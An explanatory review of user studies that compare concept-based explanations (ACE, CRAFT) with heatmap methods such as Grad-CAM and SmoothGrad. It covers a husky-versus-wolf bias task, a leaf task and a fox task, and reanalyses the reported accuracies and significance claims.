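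As a rough calculation, suppose the benefit of an explanation varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess. With 21 images, the choice of images would then contribute a standard error of 20/√21, or 4.4 points. Combining this with the 3.7 points from the choice of people gives a total of 5.7, which would widen the interval for Grad-CAM's advantage on the huskies to between 10 and 32 points. Recruiting more participants would not reduce the error from the choice of images, but using more test images would. The experimenters could do this without lengthening anyone's session by giving different participants different sets.

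## How concepts are extracted and shown to participants

Fel and colleagues tested two concept methods in the husky, leaf and fox scenarios: ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which another group published in 2019, and their own CRAFT. Both methods extract concepts from a network's activations, the numbers its internal units output for an image. If pieces of many images produce similar activations, the network probably treats them as alike, and a person can look at the pieces to work out what they share.

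### ACE

Before ACE, a person had to choose the concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra". An analyst first has to collect pictures of striped things, so TCAV can only test concepts the analyst has already thought of. It would not reveal that the husky classifier relies on snow unless the analyst already suspected this.

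Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, designed ACE to find the concepts automatically. In their experiments on ImageNet, it worked as follows:

1. Take 50 training images of one class and divide each into segments (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The large pieces tend to capture whole objects, and the small ones capture textures and colours.
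2. Resize each segment to the size the network expects, fill the rest of the frame with grey, and record the network's activations at one layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that places each point in the cluster with the nearest centre.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest each centre, and drop clusters that are very small or come from only a few images.
5. Rank the remaining clusters, which are now the concepts, by their TCAV scores.

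To calculate a TCAV score, one trains a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of random images. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between them is the concept activation vector, v. The next step is to find out whether moving an image's activations slightly in this direction would raise the network's score for the class:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

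Here a is the list of activations for image x, h turns those activations into the class score, and the gradient ∇h(a) is the rate at which the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive, regardless of how large it is. If "tyre" had a score of 0.9 for the class "police van", moving the activations slightly towards "tyre" would raise the police van score for 90% of police van images.

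Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with different random images, typically 500 times, and reject the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

ACE can reveal shortcuts that nobody was looking for. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. When they removed the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

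One weakness of the method is that networks learn from full photographs, so a patch of fur surrounded by grey is an unusual input. The activations may partly reflect the grey area or the patch's outline, and Fel and colleagues argue that this can bias the concepts.

ACE also discards most of the segments it extracts. Fifty images with 145 segments each give about 7,250, and 25 clusters of 40 can retain at most 1,000 of them. Ghorbani and colleagues do this deliberately, because grass that appears in a single picture of a police van has little to do with police vans. But the same rule can remove a feature that caused a few unusual predictions, which someone trying to understand a classifier's errors may need to see.

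ACE assigns each segment to only one cluster, so a patch of fur against snow counts as either fur or snow. It can also split one apparent concept into several. In one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. Newer methods still face such problems. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (2026) measures the similarity between concepts to find duplicates and filters out noisy ones, including a "pineapple" concept whose images had little in common.

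When 30 people tried to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled. They agreed less when asked to describe each concept in one word, with an average of 56% giving the most common word or a synonym. People can evidently see that some segments belong together and still disagree about what they have in common, but they need to identify the right feature to predict a classifier.

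### CRAFT

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) starts with the images that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not. For the husky classifier's "wolf" class, these would include huskies in the snow that were misclassified as wolves. An analyst who used only correctly classified wolves would miss these mistakes, which are the best evidence that the classifier responds to the background.

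CRAFT then takes rectangular crops of these images and enlarges them to full size, so it needs no grey filling. Many modern networks are trained on crops anyway. CRAFT records the activations for each crop. In a convolutional network (the usual kind for images), it averages each activation over all positions in the crop, so grass counts as the same concept wherever it appears.

#### Splitting activations into concepts

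The activations form a table A, with one row for each of n crops and one column for each of p activations. CRAFT approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones, using a method called non-negative matrix factorization:

$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \right\rVert_F^2$$

W contains the concepts. It has p rows and r columns, where r is the number of concepts (Fel and colleagues used 25), and each column is one concept's pattern of activations. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so each concept becomes a row. U has n rows and r columns, and its entries, the coefficients, give the amount of each concept in each crop. The expression between the double bars is the difference between the real activations and the approximation. The bars with the subscript F and the exponent 2 mean the sum of the squares of the entries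 in that difference. "Arg min" means the U and W that make this error as small as possible, and the conditions under it mean that no entry in either can be negative. The factor of ½ does not affect which U and W minimize the error.

A small example with three crops, three activations and two concepts is

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{U} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{W^{\mathsf T}}$$

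Suppose the first row of Wᵀ represents snow and the second represents pointed ears. The first row of U shows that the first crop contains two units of snow and no ears. The second crop contains one unit of ears. The third contains one unit of each, because (1, 0, 1) + (0, 2, 0) = (1, 2, 1). It might show an ear against snow. K-means with two clusters would group the third crop with the second, because their activations are closer, and its description would omit the snow.

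Because there are no negative entries, CRAFT can only build a crop by adding concepts. Without this restriction, it might describe a crop as three parts fur minus two parts snow, which is hard to picture.

Real activations rarely fit so neatly, and there may be more than one solution. Finding the best one is computationally hard, so the algorithm improves U and W in turn until they settle. Different runs could therefore produce different concepts. Fel and colleagues report little variation between runs but have no mathematical guarantee of this.

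#### Ranking the concepts

A large coefficient does not make a concept important. In the example, one could double the snow coefficients in U and halve the snow row of Wᵀ without changing A. A concept can also be common in a class without affecting the prediction, like the asphalt under police vans.

CRAFT measures importance by weakening the concepts at random and recording the effect on the class score. It multiplies the coefficients for each concept i by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network, h, to get a class score Y:

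$$Y = h\left((U \odot M)\,W^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

M is the list of random multipliers, and ⊙ means that each concept's coefficients are multiplied by its own multiplier. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from the statistical field of sensitivity analysis:

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}\left(Y \mid M_{\sim i}\right)\right]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

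M∼i is all the multipliers except Mᵢ. The 𝕍 in the numerator is the variance of the score when only Mᵢ changes and the others stay fixed, and 𝔼 averages this variance over the possible values of the others. The denominator is the variance of the score when all the multipliers change. The index is therefore the share of the score's variance that involves concept i, alone or in combination with other concepts. If snow mattered only when fur was also present, their joint effect would count towards both indices, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

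Suppose the class score in this example is three times the first activation plus half the second. For the third crop, Y = 3M₁ + M₂. M₁ and M₂ are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/12. Snow therefore contributes 9/12 to the variance of Y and ears contribute 1/12, for a total of 10/12. Dividing by the total gives indices of 0.9 for snow and 0.1 for ears. Snow adds three times as much to the score as ears do, but its index is nine times as large because variance depends on the square of the contribution.

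Squaring also removes the sign. If snow lowered the score by three instead of raising it, its index would still be 0.9. TCAV, by contrast, measures the direction of an effect but not its size. A person needs both to predict a classifier. Someone who sees snow listed as an important concept beside the output "wolf" will naturally assume that snow counts in favour of "wolf", and a Sobol index alone can't confirm this.

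Fel and colleagues compared the two rankings on more than 100,000 ImageNet images by removing concepts in order of importance. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking, so that ranking better identified the concepts the network depended on.

#### Refining and locating the concepts

The later layers of a network tend to merge different features of the same class, so a concept found there may be hard to interpret. CRAFT can then take the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest, record their activations at an earlier layer and factor those activations, which is why its name includes "recursive".

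Splitting concepts into sub-concepts made them slightly clearer in a separate study of 73 people. Participants saw five crops and tried to pick the one that came from a different concept of the same class. The 37 participants with no machine-learning background were right 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the sub-concepts (p = .043). The 36 experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could easily be chance (p = .18). Guessing would give 20%, so people recognized most of the groupings but far from all.

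The last step is to find the concepts in a whole photograph. CRAFT keeps W fixed and searches for the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the photograph's activations. To draw a heatmap for snow, it must calculate how each pixel affects the snow coefficient. There is no direct formula for this because the coefficient comes from a search. CRAFT instead uses implicit differentiation, which calculates how the coefficient would change with the activations from equations that the best solution must satisfy. An ordinary attribution method such as Grad-CAM can then produce the heatmap, called a concept attribution map.

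### What the participants saw

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with and without concept attribution maps. They called the version without maps CRAFTCO, for "CRAFT Concept Only", and included it for a fairer comparison with ACE, which does not produce them.

| Condition | Explanation | What it adds to an ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | One heatmap of the influential pixels | |
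| ACE | Example segments for each concept | Which features recur across images |
| CRAFTCO | Example crops for each concept | Which features recur across images |
| CRAFT | Example crops and concept attribution maps | Which features recur, and where each one is in this image |

If a classifier recognizes an animal by its pointed ears, a set of crops might show pointed ears of different colours against different backgrounds, which makes it easier to see that the shape is what matters. CRAFTCO participants would still have to find the ears in each training photograph themselves. A concept attribution map marks the ears separately from other concepts in the photograph, such as snow, whereas an ordinary heatmap combines everything that influenced the prediction.

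The concept displays have two disadvantages compared with a heatmap. First, they don't directly show which pixels drove a particular prediction. ACE and CRAFTCO describe a class as a whole, and a concept attribution map shows where a concept is, not how much it affected the output. Second, people have to interpret the crops themselves. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name and may encourage confirmation bias, and they suggest adding automatic captions.

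The importance scores could help people focus on the right concepts. The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether participants saw the scores as numbers, as a ranking or only through the choice of concepts. It also doesn't give the number of concepts shown or the number of crops for each. These details could matter a great deal in a task that takes five to eight minutes. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023), which included studies with 125 people, found that existing explanations used hundreds or thousands of concepts, far more than people could handle.

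Crops may also help by giving participants more examples, whatever the quality of the concepts. They can come from photographs outside the 15 training images, so the concept groups may have seen parts of many more pictures that the classifier had called "wolf". The baseline and heatmap groups did not see these extra examples. To measure this effect, experimenters could show another group random crops from images with the same classifier output.

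In the husky scenario, 32 people saw CRAFT, 22 saw CRAFTCO and 22 saw ACE. These add up to 76, but Fel and colleagues report a total of 84.

### Extraction and importance as separate choices

ACE and CRAFT each pair a way of finding concepts with a way of ranking them, but the methods can be combined in other ways. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the extraction methods all approximate the same table A as a product of coefficients and concepts, but impose different restrictions. K-means assigns each piece of an image to only one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative coefficients but requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few concepts at a time.

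They compared three of these methods on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for a ResNet50. Lower numbers are better for reconstruction error and instability, which measures how much the concepts change when the method uses different subsets of the images.

| Extraction method | Reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (as in ACE) | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
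| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorization (as in CRAFT) | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

Non-negative factorization reproduces the activations almost as accurately as PCA, but it uses fewer concepts for each image and its concepts are much more stable. These measures don't show whether a person could use the concepts to predict the classifier's output.

The second choice is how to rank the concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that this is the same problem as making a heatmap, with concepts in place of pixels. Besides TCAV's gradient and the Sobol index, they adapt seven more solutions from existing attribution methods. They prove that four of the seven give the best possible ranking on three standard faithfulness tests if the concepts come from the network's second-to-last layer.

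The example with snow and ears suggests why the Sobol index is not one of the four. At that layer, the class score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, so the best ranking runs from the most positive contribution to the most negative. A Sobol index ignores the sign and could put a strongly negative concept at the top. The rest of the paper combines non-negative factorization with Integrated Gradients, one of the four. Participants in the benchmark had tested a different combination.

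*FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to calculate concept activation vectors. TCAV and ACE produced similar explanations when this method replaced their usual one.

A prediction experiment, by contrast, gives one score to the whole method. ACE and CRAFTCO differ in how they cut up images, group the pieces, rank the concepts and display the examples. If people predict better with CRAFTCO, any of these differences could be the reason. Non-negative factorization might find better concepts, or people might just recognize rectangular crops more easily than irregular segments. Comparing CRAFT with CRAFTCO is more informative because only the concept attribution maps differ. To isolate the effects of the other parts, experimenters would have to change them one at a time, for example by ranking CRAFT's concepts with TCAV and keeping the display the same.

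Colin and colleagues criticize the HIVE evaluation for simplifying some explanation methods to make the task easier. They argue that complexity is a real property of an explanation, so removing it makes the comparison unfair. This is a good argument against simplifying the explanations themselves, but it applies less well to the number of crops on a screen or their layout, which the experimenters choose and could change without altering the method.

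## Concepts against heatmaps in bias detection and leaf classification

Explanations helped people predict the classifier in two of the benchmark's three scenarios, the huskies and the leaves. In both, the group that saw CRAFT's crops and concept attribution maps had the highest average accuracy. It beat the best heatmap group by 12 percentage points on the huskies and by about one point on the leaves.

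The concept methods competed with six attribution methods:

- Saliency marks the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the class score.
- Gradient × Input multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- SmoothGrad averages Saliency maps over 80 slightly altered copies of the image.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, a tenth of the image's size, and records how much the score changes.
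- Grad-CAM works from the network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a coarse grid, and enlarges the result.

The table gives the percentage of the classifier's outputs that each group predicted correctly in each of the three sessions, along with the average and the published Utility score. Colin and colleagues collected the baseline and heatmap results, and Fel and colleagues added the last three rows.

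| Explanation | Huskies, sessions 1, 2, 3 | Average | Utility | Leaves, sessions 1, 2, 3 | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 55.7, 66.2, 62.9 | 61.6 | 1.00 | 70.1, 76.8, 78.6 | 75.2 | 1.00 |
| Saliency | 53.9, 69.6, 73.3 | 65.6 | 1.06 | 83.2, 88.7, 82.4 | 84.8 | 1.13 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.8, 63.3, 67.9 | 65.7 | 1.06 | 76.5, 82.9, 79.5 | 79.6 | 1.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4, 72.8, 73.2 | 71.1 | 1.15 | 82.5, 82.5, 85.3 | 83.4 | 1.11 |
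| SmoothGrad | 68.7, 75.3, 78.0 | 74.0 | 1.20 | 83.0, 85.7, 86.3 | 85.0 | 1.13 |
| Occlusion | 71.0, 75.7, 78.1 | 74.9 | 1.22 | 78.8, 86.1, 82.9 | 82.6 | 1.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6, 85.7, 84.1 | 82.5 | 1.34 | 81.9, 83.5, 82.4 | 82.6 | 1.10 |
| ACE | 68.8, 71.4, 72.7 | 71.0 | 1.15 | 79.8, 73.8, 82.1 | 78.6 | 1.05 |
| CRAFTCO (crops only) | 82.4, 87.0, 85.1 | 84.8 | 1.38 | 78.8, 85.5, 89.4 | 84.6 | 1.12 |
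| CRAFT (crops and maps) | 90.6, 97.3, 95.5 | 94.5 | 1.53 | 86.2, 86.6, 85.5 | 86.1 | 1.15 |

### Which heatmaps helped

In an analysis of variance, Colin and colleagues found differences among their eight groups on both the huskies (F(7, 234) = 9.19, p < .001) and the leaves (F(7, 232) = 4.29, p < .001). Tukey's test, which compares every pair of groups and corrects for the number of comparisons, showed that Grad-CAM (p < .001), Occlusion (p = .01) and SmoothGrad (p = .034) beat the baseline on the huskies. On the leaves, Saliency (p = .004), SmoothGrad (p = .007) and Integrated Gradients (p = .03) beat it. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the six heatmap methods because it was the only one to beat the baseline in both scenarios.

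They also write that every heatmap method helped in the husky task, which overstates the results. Saliency and Gradient × Input raised average accuracy by only about four points, roughly one standard error, and after the first session the Saliency group scored slightly lower than the baseline group.

An earlier version of Colin and colleagues' paper, with the same number of participants in each scenario, reports weaker results. The F values are 4.58 for the huskies and 3.12 for the leaves, and Grad-CAM is the only heatmap that significantly beats the baseline on the huskies (p = .002). It is unclear what changed between the versions. If the group averages were the same in both, the earlier F value implies that individual accuracies on the huskies had a standard deviation of about 20 points instead of 14. Grad-CAM's benefit holds in both versions, but those of Occlusion and SmoothGrad depend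 on the analysis.

Saliency was one of the two worst methods on the huskies and one of the two best on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the two classifiers rely on features of different sizes. The husky classifier uses the background, a large area that a Saliency map tends to break into scattered specks. A viewer can't easily tell whether the specks mean "the snow" or a complicated set of small details. The leaf classifier seems to use the veins or the edge of the leaf, which specks can mark precisely. Grad-CAM and Occlusion maps are too coarse to pick out a vein.

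This explanation fits the huskies well, where Grad-CAM beat Saliency by 17 points. The evidence is weaker for the leaves, where Grad-CAM was only 2.2 points behind Saliency, less than one standard error. Colin and colleagues say that people seemed to take longer to notice the fine features with the coarse maps, but the Grad-CAM group scored 81.9% in the first session, close to the Saliency group's 83.2%.

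The Deletion test, a standard automatic test of how faithful a heatmap is, would have led to the wrong choice of heatmap for the huskies. It removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the class score falls. It ranked Saliency first and Grad-CAM last. It also gave the control maps, which don't depend on the classifier, a better score than Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, the three methods that significantly helped people. These rankings may reflect flaws in the test more than the heatmaps' faithfulness, since a heatmap that reveals nothing about the classifier shouldn't outrank one that lets people predict it.

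### CRAFT's results in two comparisons

According to the abstract of the CRAFT paper, the method "significantly improves on two of the three test scenarios". Fel and colleagues report no significance test for these results in the main text or the appendix on the human experiments, so the table below gives new estimates of the differences in percentage points, with the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. The intervals assume that individual scores vary as much in the concept groups as in the 2022 groups, with standard deviations of about 14 points on the huskies and 10 on the leaves. The best heatmap was Grad-CAM on the huskies and SmoothGrad on the leaves.

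| Comparison | Huskies | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT minus no explanation | +32.9 ± 7 | +10.9 ± 5 |
| CRAFT minus the best heatmap | +12.0 ± 7 | +1.1 ± 5 |
| CRAFTCO minus the best heatmap | +2.4 ± 8 | −0.4 ± 5 |
| CRAFT minus CRAFTCO | +9.6 ± 8 | +1.5 ± 5 |
| CRAFTCO minus ACE | +13.9 ± 8 | +6.0 ± 5 |
| ACE minus no explanation | +9.4 ± 8 | +3.4 ± 5 |

The claim that CRAFT "improves" people's predictions is right for both scenarios if the comparison is with no explanation, but only for the huskies if the comparison is with a heatmap. The leaf result is compatible with CRAFT being several points better or worse than SmoothGrad.

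On the huskies, participants in the baseline group got an average of about eight of 21 predictions wrong, compared with between three and four in the Grad-CAM group and just over one in the CRAFT group. The CRAFT group made 86% fewer errors than the baseline group, and the Grad-CAM group made 54% fewer. Most people in the CRAFT group must have found a rule that worked, because with an average error rate of 5.5%, at most three of the 32 participants can have done no better than chance. The Grad-CAM group's average error rate was high enough that about a third of the group could have been guessing.

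The size of the lead over Grad-CAM is less certain. Comparing the best concept method with the best of six heatmaps selects one of many possible comparisons. A Tukey test across all 11 groups, including the control, would require a difference of nearly 12 points on the huskies for significance, which makes CRAFT's lead borderline. With the standard deviation of 20 points that the earlier analysis implies, the lead would not be significant. But both calculations probably overstate the noise, because scores in a group that averages 94.5% have little room to vary. *VisionLogic* notes about its own data that accuracies clustered near 100% also violate the assumptions of an analysis of variance, and recommends rank-based tests. Fel and colleagues did not publish each participant's score, which would have settled the question.

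### Why a background bias suits concepts

The husky classifier predicts "wolf" when a photograph contains snow. This rule is easy to put into words, and a person who knows it can apply it to a new photograph at a glance, without weighing features against each other or knowing anything about dogs.

A faithful concept explanation should make this rule almost explicit. CRAFT takes its crops from images that the classifier called "wolf", and some of these crops should show snow and no animal. Someone who sees a row of snowy patches under the answer "wolf" can immediately rule out the ears, snout and fur. The crops also show the direction of the effect, which CRAFT's importance score does not. If snow recurs among the "wolf" images and grass among the "husky" images, then snow clearly counts towards "wolf" and grass towards "husky".

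A heatmap gives the same information less directly. It marks the snow in one photograph, along with whatever else mattered there, and the viewer has to notice that the marked areas in several photographs all contain snow. Many people did notice, since the Grad-CAM group reached 82.5%. CRAFT's 12-point lead therefore came in a scenario where showing only the location should have been enough for most people. This suggests that the crops and maps helped people find an easy pattern faster and more reliably. The CRAFT group had already reached 90.6% after five training images.

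The leaf classifier is a VGG-16, an older image network, and its rule has no everyday name. If it relies on how the veins branch or on the teeth along the edge, a set of crops would show many close-ups of veins or edges. A botanist might see at once what they share, but a layperson has to work out which property of the veins matters and then recognize it in a whole leaf, without seeing crops from the test image.

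The baseline group's high accuracy on the leaves limits the Utility score, but it doesn't fully explain the small gain. The CRAFT group still got 14% of its predictions wrong, or about three in 21, so a better explanation could have raised accuracy by up to 14 more points. CRAFT removed 44% of the baseline group's errors and SmoothGrad removed 40%, so more than half remained with either kind of explanation.

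These two scenarios can't show that the nameable rule caused the difference, because they also differ in the network, the images, how much people learned from examples alone and whether the experimenters balanced right and wrong answers. A direct test would keep the photographs and train several classifiers on them, one biased by snow and others by something harder to describe, such as a slight blur or the texture of the fur.

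### What the maps add to the crops

On the huskies, the CRAFTCO participants, who saw only the crops, scored 84.8%, about the same as the 82.5% for people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. On the leaves, they scored 84.6%, between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. So, as far as groups of this size can show, learning only "what" the classifier looked for helped people no more than learning only "where" it looked. CRAFT had a clear advantage only on the huskies, and only when participants learned both.

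It is surprising that location mattered here, since people can find the snow in a photograph without a map. The maps may have helped participants interpret the crops. A white, blurry crop could be snow or the pale fur of a husky, and a map that highlights the ground and not the dog would show which it was. The maps may also have connected the general explanation to the five training images, so that participants could check their idea of the rule against each one.

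Maps should help more on the leaves, where the features are small and hard to spot. In the first session, the CRAFT group, which had maps, scored 86.2%, against 78.8% for the CRAFTCO group, which had only the crops. By the third session, CRAFTCO was ahead, with 89.4% against 85.5%. The maps may speed up learning, with people who have only the crops catching up later. However, each figure is based on seven images per person, and the test images change between sessions, so the crossover could easily be chance.

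The 9.6-point difference on the huskies is also uncertain. Its interval runs from about 2 to 17 points, and it would include zero if calculated with the larger standard deviation.

CRAFT's maps are themselves Grad-CAM heatmaps, each drawn for one concept, so the CRAFT group received crops plus a set of heatmaps. Fel and colleagues did not test the same crops with an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, which might have worked just as well, at least for a classifier with one dominant feature. The experiment therefore supports showing people examples and locations together, but it does not show that each concept needs its own map.

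### ACE and the choice of extraction method

ACE also shows people concepts without their locations, yet its group did much worse than CRAFTCO's. The ACE group scored 71.0% on the huskies, the same as Integrated Gradients and 11.5 points below Grad-CAM. On the leaves, it scored 78.6%, the lowest of the nine explanation methods and less than two points above the control maps. In the second leaf session, it scored three points lower than people who had seen no explanation.

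The choice of concept method matters at least as much as the choice between concepts and heatmaps. Someone who knew only the ACE results would conclude that concepts are no better than heatmaps and perhaps worse, while the CRAFT results alone would lead them to conclude that concepts are better. On the huskies, the gap between ACE and CRAFTCO is 13.9 points, which is larger than the gap between CRAFT and the best heatmap and nearly as large as the 17 points between the best and worst heatmaps.

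The grey filling around ACE's segments may be part of the reason. Fel and colleagues illustrate the problem with churches, garbage trucks and English springers, for which CRAFT's crops show recognizable things such as stained glass, a truck door or fluffy ears. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the filling from the effects of other differences between the two methods.

The evidence that CRAFTCO beats ACE is fairly good in the husky experiment, even though each group had only 22 people. In the leaf experiment, with 31 people in the CRAFTCO group and 24 in the ACE group, the interval for the difference barely excludes zero. Both results favor CRAFTCO, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

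### How fair the comparison is

Fel and colleagues recruited participants to test ACE, CRAFTCO and CRAFT, but reused the 2022 figures for the baseline and heatmaps. If the later participants were better at the task for reasons unrelated to the explanations, every concept method would look better than it is, even in a direct comparison with Grad-CAM.

The ACE results make it unlikely that the later participants had a large advantage. If they had a 12-point advantage on the huskies, enough to explain all of CRAFT's lead over Grad-CAM, removing it would put ACE at 59%, below the group that saw no explanation. The concept groups also did no better than the baseline group on the foxes. But an advantage of two or three points would not show up in data like these, and it would be larger than CRAFT's entire lead over the heatmaps on the leaves. Only new baseline and heatmap groups, recruited at the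 same time as the concept groups, could rule out an advantage that small.

The husky group sizes add up to 76, eight fewer than the stated total of 84. The leaf group sizes match their stated total of 87, with 32 people for CRAFT, 31 for CRAFTCO and 24 for ACE. The most likely reason for the husky mismatch is an error in one of the figures. If the eight missing people had instead been in the CRAFT group, guessed at random and been left out of its average, including them would lower that average from 94.5% to 85.6%. CRAFT would still be 24 points above the baseline, but only three above Grad-CAM. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a few people can change the average substantially in groups this small.

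The people who invented CRAFT also ran the test. All four people who wrote the original benchmark paper also co-wrote the CRAFT paper. The scenarios, the number of sessions and the scoring were already public, so they didn't choose a new task to suit their method. But they knew that the husky classifier relied on the background, and they decided how to display the concepts from both CRAFT and the competing method, ACE, which they also ran. Even careful researchers can spend more effort on making their own method clear, and participants can't tell a poor concept from a poorly displayed one.

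The only independent repetition so far did not reproduce CRAFT's success on the huskies. *VisionLogic* reran the experiment with new participants and a new baseline, and found a Utility score of 0.89 for CRAFT and 1.01 for ACE. The rerun marked every method's concepts with boxes on the image, so it did not repeat the display that had worked so well for Fel and colleagues. The paper's own method had the highest score, 1.25.

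## The fox task, where no explanation helped

In the third scenario, people had to predict whether a ResNet50 would call an animal a kit fox or a red fox. Those who studied only the examples and the network's outputs correctly predicted 59.9% of its choices. The Saliency group scored about the same, at 60.0%, and every other group scored lower. Colin and colleagues collected the first eight rows of the table, and Fel and colleagues added the last three, with 26 people for CRAFTCO, 22 for CRAFT and 31 for ACE.

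| Explanation | Sessions 1, 2, 3 | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 58.8, 62.2, 58.8 | 59.9 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 60.7, 59.2, 48.5 | 56.1 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 61.7, 60.2, 58.2 | 60.0 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.4, 58.3, 58.3 | 58.7 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × Input | 50.0, 57.6, 62.6 | 56.7 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 50.3, 55.0, 61.4 | 55.6 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 51.0, 60.2, 55.1 | 55.4 | 0.92 |
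| Grad-CAM | 54.4, 52.5, 54.1 | 53.7 | 0.90 |
| CRAFTCO (crops only) | 55.5, 49.5, 53.3 | 52.8 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT (crops and maps) | 56.5, 50.6, 49.4 | 52.2 | 0.87 |
| ACE | 48.4, 46.5, 46.1 | 47.0 | 0.78 |

Colin and colleagues found no significant differences among their eight groups (F(7, 233) = 1.26, p > .05). They had some reason to expect this, having chosen ImageNet partly because Shen and Huang had found in 2020 that attribution maps did not help people on it.

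The concept groups fell further behind the baseline, ACE by 12.9 points, CRAFT by 7.8 and CRAFTCO by 7.2. If individual scores varied as much as in the 2022 groups, each of these differences has a 95% margin of about 6 points. The shared baseline group may have been unusually good, but the 79 people who saw concepts also did worse than the six heatmap groups, averaging 50.3% compared with 56.7%.

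Random guessing would give 50%, so the concept groups show no sign of having learned anything useful. ACE's Utility score of 0.78 is below the 0.83 expected from guessing, although its accuracy of 47.0% is close enough to 50% that the difference could be chance. The baseline group got about two more predictions right out of 21 than expected from guessing. The examples therefore contained something people could learn, and the concept explanations may have distracted people from it.

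The *VisionLogic* rerun also found no explanation that beat the baseline on the foxes. Its own method came closest, with a Utility score of 0.98, and ACE scored about 0.93. But the baseline group averaged 85.7% in the rerun and 59.9% in the original, so the two fox tasks can't have been equally difficult. If half the rerun's images had been errors, as in the original, someone who always gave the labelled species would have scored 50%, so either the rerun used a different mix of images or its classifier followed a pattern that people could easily see. Explanations may not have helped in the rerun because the examples alone taught participants most of what they needed, but that can't be why they didn't help in the original.

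### Faithfulness and complexity

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why heatmaps might have failed on the foxes. One was that the heatmaps were not faithful to the network. The researchers measured faithfulness with Deletion, the pixel-removal test. If poor faithfulness were the cause, the heatmaps should have scored lower on the foxes than in the other two scenarios, but they did not. Two other automatic tests, Insertion and μFidelity, were no better at predicting which explanations would help people.

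In the scenarios where heatmaps did help, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. Colin and colleagues conclude that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) interprets the same plot more cautiously, noting the negative correlations on the huskies and leaves but adding that the correlations change from task to task and seem "very random". The textbook's reading is safer because each scenario had only six methods.

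The Deletion test replaces removed pixels with another value, such as black, which can favour heatmap methods that use the same replacement internally. The altered image may also be unlike the images the network was trained on, so the score might fall more because the input is strange than because evidence was removed. The weak relationship between Deletion and Utility could therefore mean that faithfulness matters little to people, or that Deletion measures it badly.

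The second possible reason was that an explanation might be faithful but too complex for anyone to use. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the heatmap, but there is no general way to compute it. Colin and colleagues approximated it with the size of the heatmap as a compressed JPEG file, which is smaller for a smooth blob than for thousands of scattered specks.

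On the huskies, simpler heatmaps were more useful, and the simplest was the most useful. The leaf results were inconclusive. The fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity did not explain why they failed. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that file size is only a rough guide to how hard a picture is to understand. It would be an even poorer guide for concepts, because a crop of plain snow and a crop of plain fur might have similar file sizes even if people could name only one of them.

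### Similarity between the two classes

The third measure did distinguish the foxes from the other scenarios. Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each heatmap marked as most important and compared the patches for one class with those for the other. Their score was 1 minus LPIPS, which measures how different two images are using a neural network's activations and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. A higher score means the important parts of the two classes look more alike.

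| Heatmap method | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
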